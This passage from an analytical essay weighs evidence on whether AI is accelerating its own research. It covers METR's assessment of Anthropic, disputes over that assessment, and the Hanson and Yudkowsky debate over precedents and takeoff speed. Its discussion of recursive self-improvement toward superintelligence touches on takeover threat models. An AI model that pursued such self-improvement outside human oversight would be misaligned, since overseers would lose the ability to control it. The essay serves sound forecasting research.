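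Ord questions the first figure because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that jump, Ord finds the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A rough calculation shows how both readings can fit the same scores. Anthropic earlier estimated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above that trend line. A year at 1.4 times the old pace would add about 19 points, and the 5.8-point jump would bring the total to nearly 25, or 1.8 times the old annual gain. One year that includes a large jump is therefore too short to distinguish a steeper trend from a one-time jump.

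The unreleased models give some reason to prefer METR's reading. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing only a step at Mythos, but he thinks the later internal models rule this out. METR also repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, statistical methods and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had not redacted. This may be true, but outsiders have to trust METR because they have nothing to check.

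Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. In the first case, part of the acceleration should end once Anthropic has caught up.

The index mainly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies can train models on such tasks relatively easily, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less. The index may also miss real progress. METR notes that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

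### Did AI cause it?

AI progress can accelerate without AI doing any of the research, because people can also invent new kinds of models that raise the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR thinks that a breakthrough, new data or a wave of hiring may have helped start Anthropic's acceleration, but that none of these explains why it lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance, since the faster pace began in about October 2025, soon after Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The timing is only modest evidence, because many other things at Anthropic changed that year.

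The economist Karthik Tadepalli first checked the doubling against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but he ended up convinced. At the end of November, however, he disputed the 80% figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments too. Once he accounts for those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

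His argument does not contradict METR's finding about computing power, which concerned the chips used to train models. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples. Tripling labour alone would have raised progress about 1.8-fold, and tripling computing power alone about 1.6-fold. Labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, so METR's 80% would become about 44%.

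One could reply that Anthropic bought the extra chips because of AI, so their effect should also be credited to AI. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they imply different forecasts. If the acceleration came mostly from AI labour, it could continue on existing chips. If it also needed far more chips for experiments, it can continue only as long as Anthropic can pay for them and factories can make them.

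### Anthropic's own threshold

The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures the company plans to take as its models become more capable. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one threshold in the policy has two conditions. First, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

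Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to twofold.

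In September, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic more cautiously estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's conclusion six weeks later is compatible with that lower limit. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

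Anthropic has since changed its position. In a filing for its stock market launch in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest filing that it has now crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

### Cotra's extrapolation

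Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive.

1. Capability depends on both the computing power used for training and the quality of the methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve by more than twice the old rate to double overall progress. Cotra estimates two to three times, allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. (If methods had produced half of the earlier progress, for example, they would now have to improve three times as fast.)
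2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not also grow faster, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, which is about four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the gain in labour may need to be about tenfold.

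Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match provides less support than it seems to, because METR gives those polls so little weight. Her result also depends on how much Anthropic expanded its experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, finding better methods three times as fast takes 7.4 times as much labour if experiments do not speed up, but only three times as much if computing power for research also triples.

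Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. Better AI would speed up researchers more, they would produce the next AI sooner, and so on. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her third step also gives a reason for caution, because ideas are getting harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether productivity grows faster than that difficulty, and the extrapolation assumes it does.

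The assessment changed the minds of some people who had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After the report, he said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely.

### Christiano's gradual automation

METR's finding that AI mainly assists people is close to what Christiano has long expected of recursive self-improvement. In 2022 he wrote that AI improving itself would most likely look like AI systems doing research and development much as people do. He did not expect a crucial point at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself, because its ability to do so would grow gradually.

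On his view, premise 1 becomes true gradually, and research speeds up a little each time AI takes over another task. The effect can be large well before AI works alone. In a related criticism, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but thought the report's evidence was not good enough to show this.

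Fitting two straight lines to a gentle curve produces a bend where the lines meet, so the bend found in October 2025 does not by itself show that the change was sudden rather than gradual.

Christiano's view also makes AI research look more like chip design, where engineers handed one stage after another to software but kept the decisions about what to build. AI laboratories may eventually hand over those decisions too, though METR's interviews suggest they have not yet done so for the most important work.

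### The four questions applied to AI research

Anthropic uses its newest models, including unreleased ones, to develop their successors, so each model helps build the next. The models do most of the coding and, by the company's own rating, about a quarter of the research from start to finish under supervision. Nobody has measured their share of the thinking that determines whether a new model will be better. Still, AI now takes part in more stages of its own improvement than machine tools or chip-design software ever did.

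Laboratories also deliberately change the systems that produce improvements. OpenAI is trying to build a model that can do AI research, and agents built by Zhang and colleagues rewrote their own tools to write better code. Barnett's bacteria became better at switching form only because the researchers kept replacing the lineages that failed.

It is harder to tell whether each round makes the next one easier or faster, because AI can speed up research without sustaining the acceleration. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops getting more useful. Progress jumps, but slows again as the easier ideas run out. AI has to become steadily more useful to keep the pace at twice its old level, and its usefulness must grow faster still for the pace to keep rising without faster growth in staff or chips.

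METR's assessment is good evidence that AI has sped up research at one company, probably substantially. It does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but the public cannot judge how strong those signs are.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for the loop to sustain itself allows a rough check. In their main estimate, each index point has to raise research effort by 15%. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain about 26 points in a year, so research effort would have to rise about 38-fold, or about sixfold under their most favourable assumption of 7% per point. Cotra's tenfold gain in labour amounts to only about a threefold gain in research effort, because she gives labour and experiments equal weight.

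This suggests the loop is still below the threshold, though the calculation treats Anthropic's index and Epoch's as equivalent and relies on very uncertain inputs. The pace over the next few generations of models would be better evidence. If it keeps rising while Anthropic's staff and computing power, including the chips for experiments, grow no faster than before, a self-sustaining loop will become the most likely explanation.

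## How much a weak precedent can tell a forecaster

None of the precedents matches AI research closely, but that alone does not make them bad guides. Every technology is new in some respect, and if any new feature made the past useless as a guide, nobody could forecast anything. Hanson made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Whence Your Abstractions?*, writing that everything is new to us at some point.

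A new feature matters only if it changes something that drives the quantity being forecast. Suppose the city that estimates a tram line's construction time from its last thirty lines plans the first one to use battery-powered trams and to run under a river. The batteries hardly affect construction time, but the tunnel could add years, and the old lines provide no information about tunnels. The planners should estimate the time for laying track from the old lines and the time for tunnelling from other sources.

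By this test, AI's role in its own improvement is relevant if AI does work that used to limit progress. METR's assessment suggests that AI already does such work at Anthropic, even if Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share in the acceleration is right. But this shows only that forecasters could go wrong by relying on older records, not how far or in which direction.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement of his position, Hanson grants that AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But he says that many dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If "many dozens" means sixty, and one new factor caused each jump, then only one new factor in twenty caused a jump. A forecaster therefore needs a specific reason to expect this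 one to do so. Yudkowsky offers a reason, but he and Hanson disagree about what kind of reasoning to trust.

### Hanson's hammer

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson argues that whether two things are similar depends on why someone is comparing them. He gives the example of a hammer, whose length and head mass largely determine how hard it hits. Its length and conductivity make it dangerous in a thunderstorm, and its colour and texture determine how it would look on a wall. A mask of the same colour is therefore a useful comparison for a decorator, but not for somebody packing a toolbox.

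Each of these descriptions is an abstraction that leaves out some details to emphasise others. Hanson wants forecasters of AI to use abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth, because researchers have already tried them on many past cases. He thinks the creation of machine minds, described in those terms, resembles the earlier jumps in growth. He gives less weight to abstractions that people invented for the disputed case and never tested on anything else.

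Hanson treats the three jumps as a "useful if weak" starting point, without claiming that a hidden law makes every jump alike. The jumps were very rare, each spread its gains more equally than the last, and better ways of sharing innovations seem to have caused them. A single AI project that overtakes the world by redesigning itself would differ from them in both cause and effects.

Psychologists have found that predicting from similar past cases often works better than detailed planning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each trip to the shops. Extra detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate. Yudkowsky accepts this evidence but points out that this year's shopping is very like last year's.

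His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* illustrates how the method becomes less reliable as the new case differs more from the past ones. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours. The same observations are a poorer guide to how long a cat will sleep, and poorer still to death, which people have often compared to sleep. One speaker objects that every manager of a software project will now claim that their project is too different from past ones to be judged by them, and the other replies that such managers are fools.

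That reply is too quick, because a person inside a project can't always tell a real exception from an excuse. Hanson warned in 2008 that people would find reasons to exempt AI from the historical pattern, as investors had once exempted internet companies from the old rules of business. The test for tram lines helps here. A manager who says the team is unusually talented has named a difference, but many late projects had talented teams, so the manager also has to show that the difference removes whatever made those projects late.

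Yudkowsky takes it as a warning sign that people find different reference classes obvious. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky also thinks these methods give more precise answers than the evidence allows. He quotes Hanson's 2008 forecast that the world economy would next double every week to month, and elsewhere credits him with a range of a month to a year. Both ranges extrapolate from a handful of jumps in growth, so the true uncertainty must be at least as wide as the two combined.

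### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky compares his main objection to a well-known argument in economics. In the late 1950s and 1960s, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when wages and prices were rising quickly. This relationship, called the Phillips curve, seemed to mean that governments could increase employment by accepting a little more inflation.

Trading higher inflation for lower unemployment worked only while people did not expect the inflation. Suppose workers and employers agree on a 2% pay rise because they expect 2% inflation, but prices rise by 5%. Employers receive 5% more for their goods while paying only 2% more for labour, so they hire more people. But if the central bank allows 5% inflation every year, workers come to expect it and ask for 5%. The extra jobs then disappear, while the inflation remains. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation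 and high unemployment.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation economists measure under one policy can break down under another, because the new policy may change something the old one held steady, such as people's expectations. He argued that economists should instead model what people want and what constrains them, since these are more likely to stay the same when policy changes.

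Yudkowsky compares Moore's law to the Phillips curve. Moore's law held while the engineers' brains stayed the same, so it gives no evidence about what would happen if their brains changed. The same is true of every other record of technological progress, because people with essentially the same kind of brain produced all of it.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a past trend can mislead someone who does not know what causes it. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi had calculated that after the next pull, of twelve inches, the count would keep rising, whereas someone relying on the earlier pattern would have expected it to level off again. Each neutron now produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the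 count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reactor down.

The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without those late neutrons, the count at 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small change in one hidden quantity was therefore enough to turn a levelling curve into a slow rise, and another small change would have turned that rise into a disaster.

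Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons, and he does not claim that AI behaves like uranium. This gap in understanding is the weakest point in his case against extrapolation. Fermi could replace the old trend with a calculation of which layer of bricks would make the pile self-sustaining, but AI forecasters' estimates of the returns parameter fall on both sides of 1. The Lucas critique gives them good reason to doubt the old trend but doesn't supply a new one, and Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

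Yudkowsky does think his view shows the direction in which Hanson's forecasts are likely to be wrong. Hanson mainly pictured a future economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, that grew faster largely because it had more workers. Yudkowsky argues that making minds faster, larger or better designed should bring greater returns than adding more minds of the same quality. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human, and ten people working for ten years can often achieve more than a hundred people working for one. Hanson's model leaves out all these improvements, so Yudkowsky expects its forecasts to be too low.

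Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean the modeler thinks it negligible, since every model leaves out something important. That is true, but the forecast will still be biased if the missing factors all push the same way. Models of self-improvement that leave out slow experiments and the limited supply of chips are biased in this way, because both omissions make growth look too fast.

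### Ngo on powerful abstractions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in a 2021 written conversation with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's early work relied too much on a single powerful abstraction, an optimiser that improves itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such ideas become in practice. In the abstract, an AI either improves itself or does not, but in a real laboratory AI might write most of the code while people still choose the experiments and wait for chips. Ngo therefore expected an intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare, and he found Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before any takeoff fairly strong.

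Yudkowsky answered that calling reality messy predicts very little unless one can also say how the messiness will change the outcome. He saw his own mistake differently, saying that his arguments about recursive self-improvement (RSI) were not wrong about RSI, but that laboratories first built powerful AI by training it with enormous amounts of computing power. He compared this to a new company that has sound worries about serving a million users but fails before then because it cannot hire enough programmers to build its product. He added that he had always meant RSI as a way for AI to go far beyond human ability, rather than as the way it would reach human ability.

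Ngo pointed out, and Yudkowsky agreed, that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. If that premise is false, the forecast will be wrong even if the argument about the abstraction is correct.

Ngo's point is more useful to a forecaster, who largely wants to know the order of events. METR's finding that AI mostly assists people at Anthropic also fits his picture of a loop that closes gradually. But messiness does not always mean delay. A development missing from Yudkowsky's argument produced capable AI without RSI, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why Hanson's case against rapid progress failed. So Ngo's objection supports a gradual start more than a slow takeoff.

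### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they do not expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) to lead to superintelligence. They argue that many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan also told Tim O'Reilly that RSI, if it arrived, would not be an exception to the usual patterns.

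In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from building products, early use and the slower adaptation of organisations. Progress at one stage does not automatically speed up the others. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on any given day.

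Whether RSI is relevant therefore depends on what someone is forecasting. How soon hospitals reorganise their work around AI depends on doctors, regulators and insurers, so the history of ordinary technology may be a good guide even if AI designs its own successors. Those groups have much less influence on how capable the best model in a laboratory will be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so much of their view is compatible with a fast takeoff inside laboratories.

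The remaining disagreement is about the obstacles to building better AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that AI must learn from real-world failures. An agent that books travel must make mistakes with real bookings before its developers can correct them, and customers may not want to be the first to try it. This limit should be weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can test a coding agent on its own code with its own staff. The limit could matter more for judging which research directions are promising, because a mistake there may take months to show.

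In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to RSI. On a strict definition, that was still defensible in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the industry had not reached full RSI and that humans still chose the research goals. On a looser definition that includes AI helping human researchers, their statement was already out of date by then.

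They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that RSI is not a crux for them. If outside obstacles would hold back any AI, however good it was at improving itself, achieving RSI should barely affect their confidence. The most charitable reading is that they are confident but not certain about the obstacles, and that RSI would be the hardest test of those obstacles. The journalist Derek Thompson, who ranks their essay among the best writing about AI, asks what would follow if it were wrong. He contrasts the essay with the expectation of a self-improving cycle that has no precedent in history.

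### How similarity determines weight

Probability theory shows how far a precedent should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that AI's loop would be explosive, meaning that progress would keep accelerating once AI did most of the research. The forecaster then learns that an earlier loop made steady progress. The change in the forecast depends on how likely that steady record was if AI's loop would be explosive, compared with how likely it was if AI's loop would not be.

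To keep the arithmetic simple, let the second probability be 1. If the earlier loop has little in common with AI research, it would probably have been steady in either case, so the first probability might be 0.95. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 500 have an explosive AI loop, and 475 of those also have the steady precedent. The other 500 worlds all have the steady precedent. Given the precedent, the chance of an explosive loop is 475 out of 975, or about 49%, which is barely below the forecaster's starting estimate of 50%.

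If the earlier loop closely resembled AI research, it would probably have accelerated in a world where AI's loop was explosive. The probability of a steady precedent in such a world might then be only 0.3. In that case, 150 of the explosive worlds have the steady precedent, so the chance that AI's loop is explosive falls to 150 out of 650, or about 23%.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the real precedents, none of which kept accelerating. The probabilities are illustrative.

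| Precedent | Reason its record may not apply to AI | Probability of that record if AI's loop would be explosive | Estimate after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's bacteria | Mutation does not look for improvements. | 0.99 | 50% |
| Machine tools | The tools did none of the design. | 0.95 | 49% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its underlying language model never changed. | 0.8 | 44% |
| Chip design, if engineers' fixed abilities set the pace | AI would replace the engineers. | 0.95 | 49% |
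| Chip design, if rising difficulty cancelled the gains | None, if AI research gets harder in the same way. | 0.3 | 23% |

Chip design appears twice because its weight depends on why the doublings stayed regular. Chollet thinks self-improving systems usually run into rising difficulty and new bottlenecks, so he should use a number near 0.3. Yudkowsky thinks the engineers' unchanging brains set the pace, so he should use one near 0.95, even if he and Chollet agree on every fact about the history of chips. A forecaster who finds the two explanations equally likely would use their average, 0.625, and end at about 38%.

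Weak precedents can also add up. Ten independent ones with a probability of 0.95 each would together lower the estimate from 50% to about 37%. But machine tools, chips and most of Chollet's examples from science all depended on human researchers with the same kind of brain. If that explains why one of them did not accelerate, it probably explains the others too, and the tenth case adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

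Some precedents raise the estimate instead. In Kremer's account of population, growth accelerated because new ideas led to more people who could have ideas, and AI could restore that link. If this history were 60% likely in a world where AI's loop would be explosive and 40% likely otherwise, it would raise a forecaster's probability of an explosive loop from 50% to 60%. A forecaster who counts chips and machine tools as precedents should also count this one, while allowing for how poor ancient population figures are.

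A weak precedent also can't settle an argument between people whose initial estimates are far apart. With a likelihood ratio of 0.95, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 9.5%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at about 89.5%. This may be one reason the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky changed so little over the years.

### What the precedents can still teach

A case that is weak evidence about the whole outcome can still be good evidence about one part of it. Yudkowsky lists growth records with many different shapes. Besides chess ratings, his examples include scientific papers, which have doubled in number about every 27 years, and European book production, which grew faster than exponentially after the invention of printing. He warns against treating AI's growth curve as a random draw from this list. All of the records are true at once, so a good model of progress should account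 for all of them.

A forecaster can learn some things from precedents that don't resemble AI. For example, the self-compiling compiler and EURISKO both stopped improving, and either case is enough to refute the claim that recursion always accelerates progress.

Precedents can also suggest where bottlenecks will appear. In chip design, the bottlenecks were verification and factories, so forecasters have good reason to watch the corresponding steps in AI research, judging results and running large experiments. But they cannot infer from the history of chips how long those steps will hold AI back, because better judgement about which experiments to run might make many experiments unnecessary.

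The record on difficulty also shows the direction of change more clearly than its size. Progress became harder in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, so a forecast that assumes constant difficulty goes against the evidence. But the ratio of progress to growth in effort was about 25 times as high for transistors as for corn seeds, and AI research could easily fall anywhere between the two.

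None of the precedents can show what happens when the researcher improves. The basic design of the human mind stayed the same throughout the history of invention, so that history cannot show what better minds would add. Similarly, a farmer who has put the same amount of fertiliser on every field cannot learn from any number of harvests what twice as much would do.

Forecasters can't learn from comparisons between existing brains how much faster a better AI researcher would find the next improvement. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans probably comes more from how their brains work than from brain size. Among humans, brain size correlates at only about 0.3 with general intelligence, and childhood nutrition may affect both. The best evidence would come from giving AI models of different ability the same research problems and the same number of chips.

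### Why the forecast widens in both directions

A steady record makes both a sudden explosion and a stall look unlikely. Fifty years of regular doublings in chips count against an explosion, but they also reassured investors that the next doubling would come. A forecaster who decides that the record does not apply to AI can no longer use it as evidence against either outcome.

Suppose a forecaster concludes from the history of technology that the returns parameter, r, in the growth equation lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If AI capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously, it will reach between 14 and 35 after three years. If the forecaster then stops trusting the historical comparison and widens the range for r to between 0.7 and 1.2, the projected range becomes 8.5 to 98. Its upper end is nearly three times as high as before, and its lower end is almost 40%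 lower.

The slow end of the forecast needs to allow for progress slower than the old trend. Past progress in AI depended partly on rapid growth in spending, chips and staff, and any of these could stop growing. AI could also use up the easier ideas sooner, so that a short burst gives way to a longer slowdown. Yudkowsky could object that only the fast end should move, because adding capable AI researchers to a laboratory should not slow its progress. He is right if the comparison is with the same laboratory without AI, but here the comparison is with the old trend.

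The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who relied on evolution. If they give up the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, they lose a reason to expect one great leap, but also a reason to expect a long wait before it.

A forecaster who widens a forecast can still treat some outcomes as less likely than others. Chip factories still take years to build, and an AI that waits three months for each experiment cannot finish a hundred of them in a row by next year. These limits come from knowledge of the particular steps, so they still apply when the forecaster drops the broader comparison.

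### Is the claim testable?

A critic could object that this makes the claim untestable. If no past case counts for much and the forecast allows for both a fizzle and an explosion, almost any result would seem to fit it.

A wide forecast, however, gives the right answer less probability than a narrow forecast that proves correct. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten possible ranges for next year's progress, while another relies on a historical trend and gives 91% to one range and 1% to each of the rest. The second forecaster will have given the right answer about nine times as much probability as the first if progress falls in the favoured range, but only a tenth as much if it falls anywhere else. An AI takeoff would happen only once, but laboratories release new models every few months, so people can compare such forecasts repeatedly before then.

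The Lucas critique also implies that the old trends should hold while AI does little of the research and fail as its share grows. METR's assessment is an early test of this. Anthropic's scores rose faster than the old trend as AI took over more of the coding, but this is only modest support, because it is one company's record and the cause is disputed. If progress slowed to the old trend while AI kept taking over more of the research, that would be evidence against premise 4.

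Rival theories also make smaller predictions about what will happen before superintelligence. The post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares predictions of this kind that the two men made in passing, and quotes Yudkowsky's definition of a fast rise as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. So if AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress rose only modestly, that would count heavily against his view.

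The critic is still partly right, because saying that neither evolution nor ordinary technology is a safe guide implies only that forecasts based on them will do worse than usual. A sharper prediction requires a theory of what limits progress. Chollet's and Yudkowsky's theories differ most clearly for a laboratory where AI does almost all the research while the number of chips and staff stays fixed. Each year's gains should soon begin to shrink under Chollet's theory but should grow under Yudkowsky's, at least until physical limits intervene.
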